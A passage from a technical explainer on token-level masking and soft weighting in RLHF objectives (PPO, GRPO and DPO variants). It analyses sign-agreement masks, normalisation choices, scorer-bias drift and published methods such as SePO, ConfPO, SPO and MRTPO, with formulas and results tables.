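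A deeper problem is that the usual kind of reward model can't use later text when it scores a token, as Yin and colleagues point out, so its score at "fruit" can't reflect the word "incorrect". Methods that work backwards from the finished answer's score, such as gradient influence, can take the correction into account.

The right label for "fruit" depends on what the label is for. If it judges the policy's choice at that moment, a bad score is reasonable, since most continuations would leave the false claim uncorrected and it would have been better not to make it. In a chosen answer, masking "fruit" while training on "incorrect" teaches the policy to correct an error without teaching it to make one. But if the user asked for an example of a false statement about bees, "fruit" was the right word, and penalizing it in a rejected answer would be a mistake.

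## Masking in reinforcement learning against a reward model

A token's label has no effect on training until it enters the objective. In PPO, the policy writes a batch of answers and then takes several update steps on them. Write π<sub>old</sub> for the policy that wrote the batch, and *u*<sub>t</sub> for the factor by which the current policy has changed the probability of token *t*:

$$u_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

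With a mask *m*<sub>t</sub> and a divisor *N*, training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \,\min\big(u_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(u_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

Clipping keeps one batch from moving the policy too far. With ε at 0.2, a token whose probability started at 10% gets no further push upwards once it reaches 12%, or downwards once it falls to 8%.

Li and colleagues put the mask directly after the KL term in their PPO formula. Read literally, the formula masks the KL penalty but not the reward, though their text fits the version above. Adding the mask raised their average over 12 benchmarks from 79.2% to 80.4%.

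### Signs, penalties and the value function

In GRPO every token in an answer has the same advantage, so each token's label is compared with the same sign. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that in PPO the sign can differ between tokens in the same answer. A well-rewarded answer may contain a token with a negative advantage because the value function predicted a higher return at that point. If the mask is based on comparing labels with the reward for the whole answer, it can keep a high-scoring token that was meant to be reinforced, and the negative advantage will then make that token less likely. Comparing each label with the token's own advantage, *A*<sub>t</sub>, avoids this problem.

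With that fix, the mask removes nothing when the token scores are temporal-difference errors and both λ and the baseline are 0, because the score and the advantage are then the same number and their signs always agree. The mask matters only to the extent that the advantage also includes what happened later in the answer.

Developers also have to decide how to mask the KL penalty. Some PPO code subtracts it from the reward at each token, so it reaches the policy through the advantages. Masking a token then removes the penalty from that token's own update, but the penalty still affects earlier tokens, because their advantages include later rewards. Other code adds the penalty as a separate term, which can be masked or left in place. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) masks both terms over the final answer, so nothing trains those tokens directly. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues,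 2025) masks the advantage term and applies the penalty everywhere. Applying it everywhere seems safer for a sign-agreement mask, because updates on kept tokens can change the probabilities of masked ones, and only the penalty limits those changes.

PPO's value function should train on every token, for two reasons. First, the advantage of a kept token depends on value estimates at its neighbours, which the mask may have dropped. Second, training only on kept tokens would bias its predictions. Suppose half of the answers that begin "Bees pollinate" end well, with a reward of 1, and half end badly, with a reward of −1. A value function trained on all tokens learns to predict 0 after "pollinate". If the scorer labels "pollinate" good, the mask keeps it only in the answers that end well, so a value function trained on kept tokens would learn to predict 1. An answer that then went well would look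 average, and one that went badly would look twice as bad as it was.

### Dividing by kept tokens or by all tokens

When the bee sentence scores badly, the neutral-zone mask keeps three of its ten tokens. Each kept token gets a weight of 0.33 if training divides by the number of kept tokens, or 0.1 if it divides by all ten. Dividing by all ten leaves the answer with 30% of its former weight.

A constant factor of 3.3 matters less than it seems, because the usual optimiser, Adam, rescales updates by the recent size of the gradient. What survives the rescaling is any difference between answers. Suppose a batch also contains a second ten-token answer of which the mask keeps nine tokens:

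| Divisor | Weight of each kept token, first answer | Weight of each kept token, second answer | First answer's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 tokens in the batch | 0.050 | 0.050 | 25% |
| The 12 kept tokens in the batch | 0.083 | 0.083 | 25% |
| Kept tokens in each answer, then the average of the two answers | 0.167 | 0.056 | 50% |

Dividing the loss by the number of tokens kept in each answer gives each remaining token more weight when the mask drops others. If only one token is left, it can carry the weight of an entire answer, even if it is doubtful. Dividing by the number of tokens kept across the batch avoids this.

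Published methods normalize the masked loss differently. *CARM* (2026), which masks entire answers, averages over the kept tokens in the batch and sets the loss to zero if none remain. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) divides by the total weight of the kept tokens when its mask is 0 or 1, to stop the gradient from shrinking, but by the number of all tokens when its weights are continuous. *TTPO* (2026) keeps half the tokens in each failed answer but still divides by the full length.

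Dividing by the number of kept tokens also strengthens an unmasked KL penalty. Guo and colleagues sum the penalty over all tokens but divide by the number kept, so when 3 of 10 tokens are kept, the penalty is 3.3 times as strong as it would be if averaged over all 10. This hardly mattered with their coefficient of 0.0001, but it could with the larger values common in preference learning. Averaging the penalty separately over all tokens avoids the problem.

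### Why a three-valued mask can't multiply the advantage

Li and colleagues' labels of +1, 0 and −1 can't serve as multipliers, because in a bad answer two minus signs would reward a bad token. The table compares multiplication with two alternatives, for advantages of +1 and −1:

| | Good token | Neutral token | Bad token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer, multiplied | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Bad answer, multiplied | −1 | 0 | **+1** |
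| Good answer, sign-agreement mask | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad answer, sign-agreement mask | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Good answer, label added | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| Bad answer, label added | 0 | −1 | −2 |

In a bad answer, multiplying by the mask lowers the probability of the good tokens but not the bad ones, so it is worse than using no mask, which lowers both.

Wu and colleagues add their P2T token reward to GRPO's advantage instead of multiplying, which avoids the sign error:

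$$\tilde A_t = A + \alpha R_t$$

They set α to 1 by default and suggest a smaller value, or one that grows during training, when the reward model is less reliable. If the token reward were the label itself, the result for good and bad tokens would be exactly twice the sign-agreement mask, as the table shows. Neutral tokens would differ because they would keep their ordinary advantage.

### How a scorer's bias becomes a training target

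The match between adding and masking holds more generally. For any token whose label ℓ<sub>t</sub> is +1 or −1, the sign-agreement mask gives

$$m_t A_t = \tfrac{1}{2} A_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \ell_t\, |A_t|$$

The two halves add up to *A*<sub>t</sub> when the label and the advantage have the same sign, and cancel when the signs differ. Masked training is therefore half ordinary training and half training on the scorer's label as if it were a reward, so selectively removing text from the loss adds a second objective.

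A choice between two words shows what this does. Suppose the policy is about to write either "large colonies" or "big colonies", with equal probability, and the choice has no effect on the true reward. The advantage is then +1 or −1 with equal probability, whichever word the policy picks. The scorer, however, labels "large" good and "big" bad. Let *p* be the probability of "large" and *z* its log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Writing "large" contributes *A*(1 − *p*) to the gradient on *z*, and writing "big" contributes −*Ap*. At *p* = ½ the four cases are:

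| Word written | Advantage | Chance | Push on *z*, no mask | Push on *z*, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| large | +1 | ¼ | +½ | +½ |
| large | −1 | ¼ | −½ | 0 |
| big | +1 | ¼ | −½ | 0 |
| big | −1 | ¼ | +½ | +½ |
| Average | | | 0 | +¼ |

The pushes cancel without a mask. The mask keeps "large" only when it happens to appear in a good answer and "big" only when it appears in a bad one, so both remaining cases push the policy towards "large". The average masked push is *p*(1 − *p*), which stays positive until "big" has disappeared. With a step size of 0.1, the policy would go from 50% to 90% "large" in about 130 average steps and reach 99% after about 1,100.

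The KL penalty limits the drift but doesn't prevent it. The reference model gives the two words equal probability, so the drift stops when the odds in favour of "large" reach *e*<sup>1/β</sup> to 1. With β at 0.1, that is about 22,000 to 1.

The mask can also move the policy towards the worse word. Suppose "big" is the better word, with a positive advantage 75% of the time, compared with 25% for "large". At *p* = ½, ordinary training moves *z* by −¼ on average, towards "big", but masked training moves it by +⅛, towards "large". No amount of data would correct this, because the mask removes the updates that would raise "big" after a good answer or lower "large" after a bad one. If the scorer is right and "large" is the better word, the mask speeds up learning by raising the average move towards "large" from ¼ to ⅜. Whether the mask helps therefore depends on whether the scorer is right about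 the words the policy is choosing between.

*TTPO* describes a related loss of balance. It applies GRPO only to failed answers, so correct tokens in those answers no longer get the positive updates that normally offset mistaken penalties. A sign-agreement mask removes such offsets token by token.

Clipping complicates the claim that updates from unmasked tokens cancel out. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) analyses a reward that is wrong half the time and finds that the expected gradient is zero as long as the probability ratio stays inside the clipping range. Outside the range, the gradient can be nonzero, but it points back towards the range. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a dispute over how much this matters in practice. Earlier work reported that random rewards improved the Qwen-Math models on a mathematics test. It attributed the gains to clipping, which leaves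 the probabilities of likely tokens more room to increase than those of unlikely ones, but other findings conflict with that explanation.

The drift is more serious when the scorer's errors are consistent. If it prefers "large" in some contexts and "big" in others for no reason, the effects on the policy partly cancel, whereas a consistent preference builds up. Real scorers do have such preferences. Christian and colleagues found that common words tended to score higher than rare ones, and a mask built on such scores would tend to make the policy's vocabulary plainer. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared scores based on a small Llama model with scores based on three sizes of Gemma, using the question about the greatest thing ever. In all three comparisons, "Freedom" scored relatively higher with Llama and "Love" with Gemma. A policy that might give either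 answer could thus drift towards one or the other depending on which language model the scorer was built from.

Taking the token scores from the same reward model used to score the whole answer doesn't solve the problem. Ordinary training would also favor the words that model scores higher, but in proportion to the difference in score. If "large" adds 0.01 to an answer's reward, the effect on ordinary training is tiny. A threshold ignores the size of the difference, so a difference of 0.01 between two words can have the same effect as a difference of 2 if the words fall on opposite sides of the baseline.

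A neutral zone is therefore a partial remedy. If both words fall inside it, the mask drops both and there is no drift. The same is true of any two words with the same label, since the mask keeps or drops them together. If "large" is good and "big" is neutral, the drift is half as strong.

### Masks that don't depend on the outcome

The drift in this example occurs only when the mask depends on both which word the policy wrote and whether the advantage was positive. A mask that depends only on position avoids the drift because it treats "large" and "big" alike.

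*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) tests such a mask on mathematical reasoning. It keeps the 20% of tokens in each batch where the policy's entropy was highest, and divides by the total number of tokens. The reward comes only from checking the final answer, with no scorer or KL penalty. High-entropy tokens in reasoning are often words such as "however", "suppose" and "since", where the argument could take a different direction.

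| Base model | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 66.6% | 70.7% |

The figures are averages over six benchmarks. Training on the other 80% of tokens did much worse than training on all of them. The gain grew with model size, and answers from the 32-billion-parameter model became 24% longer. Dropping most tokens can therefore help even when nobody has judged them. To show that the scores themselves help, a score-based mask has to outperform this kind of mask as well as ordinary training.

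However, an entropy mask still penalizes every uncertain word in a failed answer, including the correct ones, because it doesn't identify which words caused the failure. Sparing the correct words requires some estimate of what each part of the answer contributed.

### Estimating a span's value by sampling

Guo and colleagues get that estimate from the policy itself. Their method, Segment Policy Optimization (SPO), stops an answer at a boundary between spans, has the policy finish it several times from there, and takes the average final reward as the value *V* of that point. The advantage of span *k* is the change in value across it:

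$$A_k = V(\text{end of span } k) - V(\text{start of span } k)$$

If 6 of 9 continuations succeed from the start of a span and 3 of 9 succeed from its end, the span gets a score of −⅓, even if the answer containing it succeeded. "Large" and "big" would both get zero on average, because neither changes the chance of success.

The version for short answers divides the text into spans that each contain five cutpoints, which are tokens that the policy gave a probability below 90%. A probability mask then applies the span's advantage only to the cutpoints, on the reasoning that near-certain tokens can't have changed the outcome much. In one example, the policy should have multiplied 24 by 300 but wrote 600 times 300, and its probability dipped at the digit 6.

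Guo and colleagues trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested the mask with and without span advantages:

| | No mask | Probability mask |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one advantage per answer | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| SPO, sampled span advantages | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The mask alone closed most of the gap between GRPO and SPO. When both methods used the mask, sampling nine continuations at every boundary added only 3.1 points. Guo and colleagues suspect that leaving out near-certain tokens also reduces overfitting, which was severe in their GRPO runs. The comparison covers one small model and one dataset.

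For long answers, they sample in a tree with three levels and six branches at each split. A span's value is the average reward of the answers that continue from it, and its advantage is its value minus its siblings' average. All the samples can be used for training. With a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on the MATH500 benchmark, this version scored 73.6% with answers limited to about 2,000 tokens, compared with 62.0% for GRPO. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the scores were 84.8% and 84.0%, so the policy had mainly learned to reach correct answers in fewer tokens.

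SPO's tests used problems with a checkable answer, where every reward is 0 or 1. Even then, nine samples per boundary leave a standard error of up to 0.24 on a span's advantage. In preference learning, a reward model would have to score every finished continuation. Reward models are trained to score finished answers, so the method avoids the objection to scoring partial ones. The policy would still learn the reward model's preferences about whole answers, but in proportion to their effect on the reward, without the amplification that a mask adds. The method takes a lot of computation for ordinary chat, since dividing the bee sentence into three spans means generating and scoring 18 more continuations, nine for each of the two boundaries inside it.

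### Checking one suspected span

Sampling takes less compute when it is guided towards likely places to look. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to suggest these places. Its method, ProVer, trains agents that take many actions to complete a task, such as finding a product in a simulated shop.

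The policy attempts each task eight times. If one, two or three attempts succeed, the judge, GPT-5.4 mini, reads the shortest successful one, searches the failures for a recurring problem, and proposes up to four consecutive turns from the successful attempt that avoided it. The judge gives no score. The program restores the environment to its state just before those turns and samples eight continuations, then does the same from the state just after them. If the success rate is higher after the turns, every token the policy wrote in them receives the increase as a bonus.

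Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed. Jung and colleagues subtract the group's average without dividing by its spread, so each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75. If three of eight continuations succeed when started before the proposed turns and six of eight succeed when started after them, the success rate rises by 0.375. Those turns then get an advantage of 0.75 + 0.375 = 1.125, and the rest of the attempt stays at 0.75.

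The table gives average scores over household tasks, shopping and question answering with a search tool:

| Method | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as ProVer uses | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| SPO, adapted to agents with equal thirds as spans | 50.5 | 60.6 |
| A language model's verdicts used directly as credit | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| ProVer | 59.4 | 64.4 |

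The comparison with direct verdicts is the most informative because the same judge supplied both the verdicts and ProVer's proposals. Checking the judge's proposals against outcomes worked better than training on its verdicts. The choice of proposals also mattered. When Jung and colleagues tested randomly chosen turns instead, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.7, slightly below plain GRPO. On the search task, 62.5% of the judge's proposals earned a bonus, compared with 19.5% of the random ones. A larger judge, GPT-5.4, gave worse results than the mini version in all three environments.

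ProVer generated between 2.4% and 16.8% more tokens per step than GRPO. Each step took 10% longer on the household tasks and 62% longer on the search task.

ProVer keeps positive estimates and discards negative ones, which brings back a weak form of the masking problem. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that a worthless segment will then receive a positive bonus on average. If the true success rate is 50% both before and after the segment, and eight continuations are sampled from each point, the measured rate will be higher after the segment about 40% of the time by chance. The bonus, counting the zeros, averages about 0.1. If the judge kept proposing the same useless habit, such as checking a result twice, training would slowly reinforce it. Quadrupling the number of continuations would halve the average bonus, and keeping the negative estimates would remove it.

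### Giving each reward its own tokens

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) presents MRTPO, which trains on several checkable rewards at once and needs no extra answers. A database query, for example, can earn one reward for having the right format, another for running without an error and a third for returning the right result. Earlier methods calculate an advantage for each reward, add up the advantages and give every token the sum.

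MRTPO estimates which tokens each reward depends on. The program appends the information behind every reward to the prompt, including the required format, any error message and the correct query. It runs the finished answer through the policy and records the probabilities for the next token at each position. Then it removes the information for one reward, *k*, and repeats the run. The relevance *q*<sub>k,t</sub> is the distance between the two sets of probabilities at position *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each token's weight for that reward is

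$$w_{k,t} = (1 - c) + c\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}, \qquad A_t \propto \sum_k A_k\, w_{k,t}$$

where *q̄*<sub>k</sub> is the average relevance over the answer and *c*, set to 0.5, is the share of the advantage that follows relevance. The weights average 1, so the total credit from each reward stays the same.

In one of the paper's examples, a well-formatted query reads from a table called "telefone", which doesn't exist. Suppose the format advantage is +0.5 and the advantage for running without an error is −1. Without token weights, every token gets −0.5. Now suppose "telefone" has four times the average relevance to the error and none to the format, which gives it weights of 2.5 and 0.5, and a formatting tag has the reverse. "Telefone" then gets 0.5 × 0.5 − 1 × 2.5 = −2.25, and the tag gets 0.5 × 2.5 − 1 × 0.5 = +0.75, before rescaling and a cap on large shifts. So a correct part of a bad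 answer can gain probability even though no scorer rated that part as good.

The method also avoids most of the drift. It measures relevance by comparing all the probabilities at a position, not just the probability of the word the policy wrote, and it uses the same weights for positive and negative advantages. "Large" and "big" would therefore get almost identical weights whether the answer was good or bad.

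Zhai and colleagues compared MRTPO with GDPO, which calculates the same advantages for each reward but spreads them evenly:

| Task | Model | GRPO | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 65.4% | 67.3% | 68.6% |
| Database queries | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.9% | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| Following instructions | Qwen3 4B | 61.1% | 61.4% | 62.5% |
| Following instructions | Qwen2.5 7B | 56.5% | 56.7% | 57.4% |

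On a third task, calling software tools, the gains over GDPO were only 0.1 to 1.6 points, but the policy learned much faster. After ten steps, the smaller of two models produced the required format 97% of the time, compared with 2% with GDPO. Shuffling the weights within each answer lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on database queries to 71.0%, just below GDPO's score. Using one set of weights for all the rewards gave 72.6%, so most of the gain came from finding the relevant tokens and the rest from treating the rewards separately. The extra runs made each training step 10% to 20% longer.

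MRTPO can attribute an omission to a specific token, which labels based on edits can't do. When an answer lacked the quotation marks the instructions required, the relevance concentrated on the answer's first token, where the opening mark should have been.

The main restriction is that someone must be able to write down what each reward checks. Zhai and colleagues note that a reward for length can't be localised this way, and they leave rewards judged by a language model to later work. A general reward model is harder still, because its standard exists only in its weights, so there is no text to add to or remove from the prompt.

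## Masking in direct preference optimisation

PPO's objective has a separate term for every token, so a mask can multiply that term. DPO has one loss for each pair of answers, and the tokens' log-probabilities enter it only as sums. The effect of a mask therefore depends on where it is applied in the formula.

### Where the mask goes

With *r̂*<sub>t</sub> again standing for a token's implicit reward, the margin is a difference between two sums of token terms:

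$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T_c} \hat r^{\,c}_t - \sum_{t=1}^{T_r} \hat r^{\,r}_t, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta)$$

The superscripts mark the chosen and the rejected answer. The gradient raises the log-probability of every chosen token and lowers that of every rejected token, both with strength βσ(−Δ). The factor σ(−Δ) is the pair's weight, which equals 0.5 when training starts, because the policy and the reference model are still identical, and shrinks towards zero as the margin Δ grows.

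Li and colleagues' printed formula for adaptive-mask DPO puts the mask outside the log-sigmoid, as in −*m* log σ(Δ). There it can only act as one number for the whole pair, because Δ already sums over the tokens. Suppose the chosen answer is "Bees pollinate plants and are flying insects that buzz", the rejected answer ends in "feathered birds that bark" instead, and each has ten tokens. If all the chosen tokens are good, the sign-agreement mask with hysteresis keeps those ten and the four in "feathered birds that bark", or 14 of the 20. Averaging the mask would multiply the loss by 0.7, which shrinks the gradient for all 20 tokens equally. Summing it would multiply the loss by 14. Li and colleagues describe dropping individual tokens, which neither calculation does, so their code presumably differs from the printed formula.

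To select tokens, the mask has to stand inside each answer's sum:

$$\Delta_m = \sum_{t=1}^{T_c} m^c_t\, \hat r^{\,c}_t - \sum_{t=1}^{T_r} m^r_t\, \hat r^{\,r}_t, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\Delta_m)$$

*ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses this form to add token selection to DPO. A token with a mask of 0 drops out of the gradient, and each kept token's gradient is weighted by βσ(−Δ<sub>m</sub>).

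### The mask also changes the pair's weight

DPO scales the gradient on every token in a pair by a weight, σ(−margin). A mask that removes some tokens from the margin therefore also changes the training of the tokens it keeps. Suppose the kept tokens contribute 0.5 to the margin and the removed ones 1.5. Without the mask, the weight is σ(−2) = 0.12. With the mask, it rises to σ(−0.5) = 0.38, which makes the gradient on every kept token about three times as large. If the removed tokens had contributed −1.5 instead, the mask would have lowered the weight from 0.73 to 0.38.

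With masking, the probabilities of the kept tokens also have to change more to reach the same margin. At β = 0.1, a margin of 2 needs a total gap of 20 between the two answers' log-ratios. If that gap is spread evenly, each token's probability has to change by a factor of 2.7 over 20 tokens, but by a factor of 28 over six. Masking without adjusting β therefore trains fewer tokens more aggressively, and a comparison with plain DPO at the same β mixes the effect of training on fewer tokens with the effect of changing each one more.

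A developer who wants only the selection can calculate the weight from the full margin and treat it as a constant:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathrm{sg}[\sigma(-\Delta)]\;\Delta_m$$

As before, sg stops the gradient. The kept tokens then get the same gradient as in plain DPO, and the masked tokens get none. But the masked tokens' probabilities can still drift, which changes Δ. If this drift widens the full margin, training on the kept tokens stops before the model has learned anything from them.

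Masking also complicates the derivation of DPO. The unknown term in the implicit reward depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between the two answers. Zhao and colleagues point out that this fails once the strength of the KL penalty varies by token, because the term then depends on the text so far, which differs between the answers after their first different word. This leaves a remainder δ inside the sigmoid. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, argue that δ can be dropped because it doesn't depend on the policy being trained, and therefore doesn't change which of two policies has the larger margin. This holds for a single pair, but across a dataset δ changes how much weight each pair gets relative to the others. For example, a pair with a masked margin of 0.5 and a δ of 1.5 should have a weight of 0.12, but training without δ would give it 0.38. Zhao and colleagues more cautiously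 call their own loss an approximation.

The error may be small in practice. *TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) keeps a correction of this kind, built from the KL divergence at each position. Removing it lowered the share of safe answers from 96.7% to 95.3%.

### Sums, averages and empty masks

DPO adds up the log-ratios, so an answer with more kept tokens has more influence on the margin. SimPO, a popular variant of DPO, averages instead. It also drops the reference model and asks for a minimum gap γ. With a mask, its margin is

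$$\Delta_m = \frac{\beta}{N_c} \sum_{t} m^c_t \log \pi_\theta(y^c_t \mid x, y^c_{<t}) - \frac{\beta}{N_r} \sum_{t} m^r_t \log \pi_\theta(y^r_t \mid x, y^r_{<t}) - \gamma$$

where *N*<sub>c</sub> and *N*<sub>r</sub> count the kept tokens in each answer. Suppose a mask keeps nine tokens of the chosen answer and three of the rejected one. With sums, every kept token counts equally and the chosen answer has three times the total push. With averages, the two answers have equal totals and each rejected token counts three times as much as a chosen one. Averaging suits a mask that keeps a fixed share of tokens. As in PPO, it is riskier with a threshold, which may leave only one doubtful token.

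The sign-agreement mask can remove an entire rejected answer if its only fault is an omission. If the loss sums log-probabilities and uses a reference model, the pair then trains only the kept part of the chosen answer. If the loss averages log-probabilities and has no reference model, the rejected answer's average is zero divided by zero. Replacing that with zero causes a less obvious problem. Log-probabilities are never positive, so the margin can't rise above −γ, and the pair keeps a weight above 0.5 however long training lasts. It is safer to skip such pairs.

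### Tokens chosen by a separate model

*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SePO, a method that chooses the tokens before the main training begins. A small model, the oracle, first goes through ordinary fine-tuning and then DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 comparisons. Each token's score is the log-ratio of its probability under the oracle after DPO to its probability before. SePO then trains a larger policy on the top *k*% of tokens in each chosen answer and the bottom *k*% in each rejected one, using averaged log-probabilities and no reference model.

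Yang and colleagues kept 30% of the tokens and used oracles of about 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the answers. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard:

| Policy | Before training | DPO | SimPO | SePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 1.6% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2.3% | 5.7% | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4.2% | 10.2% | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.6% | 8.5% | 9.6% | 10.3% |
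| Llama 2 13B | 12.0% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 15.5% |

SimPO is the fairer comparison for SePO because both use the same averaging and no reference model. SePO scores less than a point higher than SimPO on the two larger Llama models.

Most of the benefit of masking may be faster training. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of kept tokens in both answers from 10% to 50%, the 7-billion-parameter model's length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 8.4% to 14.8%. It stayed at about 14.7% when they kept more, so training on half the tokens worked about as well as training on nearly all of them. In the conference version of the paper, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported saving up to 60% of GPU training hours.

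In the same experiment, keeping more of the chosen answer steadily improved the TinyLlama policy. Raising the share of the rejected answer from 10% to 90% made the policy worse at four of the five shares tested for the chosen answer. Penalising good words in a bad answer seems to do more harm than reinforcing weak words in a good one, which favours a mask that mainly protects words in the rejected answer from the penalty.

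Training on the wrong tokens can be worse than not training at all. When the oracle was trained on less than 40% of the preference data, TinyLlama ended up below its starting score. Larger policies needed better oracles, trained on at least 50% of the data for the 7-billion-parameter model and 70% for the 13-billion one. A good mask also made an older, weaker dataset usable. On that dataset, DPO lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's Arena-Hard score from 12.0% to 10.6%, while SePO raised it to 13.6%.

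SePO beat the other methods in 70% of comparisons on writing and general questions, but in only 40% on mathematics and coding. Yang and colleagues suspect that training on scattered tokens interrupts the learning of a chain of reasoning.

SePO did less well in an outside test by Zhou and colleagues, who developed T-REG. On Llama 3 8B, it scored 33.1% on Arena-Hard, the same as SimPO and below DPO's 35.9%. Its length-controlled AlpacaEval score was 48.5%, between DPO's 47.0% and SimPO's 52.5%. On Gemma 2 9B, the policy stopped producing reasonable text, even though the researchers tried many settings.

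### Tokens chosen by the policy's own confidence

ConfPO needs no oracle. It keeps a token when the policy gives it a probability no higher than the average token probability in that answer, and it applies the same rule to both answers. Because the rule doesn't measure whether a token is good, it is not a sign-agreement mask. In the rejected bee sentence, it would probably keep "feathered", but it might well keep "pollinate" too.

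The reason for masking is that tokens contribute unequally to the gradient. For a token with probability *p*, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own output score is 1 − *p*, so a token at 99% contributes almost nothing. Yoon and colleagues measured the gradients of individual tokens and found that a small minority were far larger than the rest, mostly those of low-probability tokens. The mask kept about 40% of tokens at first and 45% to 49% by the end.

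They also ran a control that kept the same share of tokens at random. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval:

| Starting model | SimPO, all tokens | Random tokens | ConfPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 27.1% | 23.3% | 28.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 27.0% | 24.0% | 28.3% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 37.0% | not tested | 39.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 48.8% | not tested | 49.1% |

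The random mask did worse than no mask, so ConfPO's gain doesn't come from training on less text. Adding ConfPO's selection to DPO helped more, raising the two base models' scores from 18.1% to 23.3% and from 25.4% to 29.4%. Training only on the confident tokens taught the policy to separate the chosen from the rejected answers but didn't improve what it wrote.

If confident tokens have tiny gradients, dropping them should hardly matter, yet it does in these results. Part of the reason must be that the average is taken over fewer tokens. When 40% remain, each gets 2.5 times its former weight. The random mask can't isolate this effect because it uses the same divisor but also drops 60% of the informative tokens. Keeping every token and raising β to match would be a better control. ConfPO's best settings used a lower β than SimPO's, which would offset some of the increase in weight.

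### Masks learned during training

Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *SparsePO*, let training find the mask. A small added network reads the reference model's internal states and outputs a weight for each token, which can't be negative and is often exactly zero. One set of weights, *m*<sup>u</sup>, applies to the implicit rewards. Another, *m*<sup>d</sup>, applies to the KL divergence *K*<sub>t</sub> between the two models' predictions at each position:

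$$\Delta = \sum_t m^u_t \hat r^{\,c}_t - \sum_t m^u_t \hat r^{\,r}_t - \beta\Big(\sum_t m^d_t K^c_t - \sum_t m^d_t K^r_t\Big)$$

The two sets can be the same or separate. A simpler version omits the added network and takes the weights directly from the reference model's activations.

What such a mask learns follows from the loss. Leaving the KL part aside, its derivatives with respect to the weights are

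$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m^c_t} = -\sigma(-\Delta)\,\hat r^{\,c}_t, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m^r_t} = \sigma(-\Delta)\,\hat r^{\,r}_t$$

Training raises the weight of chosen tokens that have already become more likely and of rejected tokens that have already become less likely. A learned mask therefore drifts towards tokens where the sign of the policy's own implicit reward already matches the preference label. No outside signal corrects this, so an early mistake in the policy can get more weight and grow. The loss can also fall even if the mask selects tokens no better, because scaling up all the weights enlarges a positive margin.

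The results depend on the task. When Christopoulou and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, the separate reward mask dropped about 80% of tokens at first and, in some runs, only 20% by the end. In programming it dropped few from the start, and they reason that this is because almost any token can break a program. A 1-billion-parameter coding model trained with the shared mask solved 64.8% of the problems in one test within 100 attempts, compared with 62.4% when trained with DPO. On a second test, HumanEval, DPO scored higher, with 46.3% against 42.7%. In summarisation, the mask gave a better balance of relevance and variety but less faithful summaries.

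They also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model to be helpful and harmless, then tested its reasoning and its ability to follow instructions. Its average score fell from 7.2 before preference training to 6.7 with the shared mask and 5.7 with DPO.

### Soft weights

A soft weight replaces the 0 or 1 with a number in between, or above. TIS-DPO takes its weights from two models that lean in opposite directions, π<sup>+</sup> and π<sup>−</sup>. Let *d*<sub>t</sub> be the log of the ratio between the probabilities that π<sup>+</sup> and π<sup>−</sup> give to token *t*. The token's weight is

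$$w_t = e^{\,\mu\,\mathrm{clamp}(d_t,\; -0.5,\; 1.5)}$$

The clamp cuts off extreme values, and μ is 1 for chosen answers and −1 for rejected ones. A chosen token can thus have a weight between 0.61 and 4.48, and a rejected token between 0.22 and 1.65. No token's weight falls to zero, and both limits are higher for chosen tokens.

In the best version, π<sup>+</sup> comes from ordinary DPO and π<sup>−</sup> from DPO with the labels swapped. On a safety dataset with Llama 2 7B, this raised the share of safe answers from 74.4% with DPO to 96.7%. Using a single model with two opposite prompts gave only 75.9%, so the scores matter at least as much as the formula. Liu and colleagues also tried random weights, and the share of safe answers fell to 21%. That control may be harsher than it looks, because they describe the weights as random numbers between the two clamp limits, −0.5 and 1.5. Taken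 literally, this would make a quarter of the weights negative and reverse the training on those tokens.

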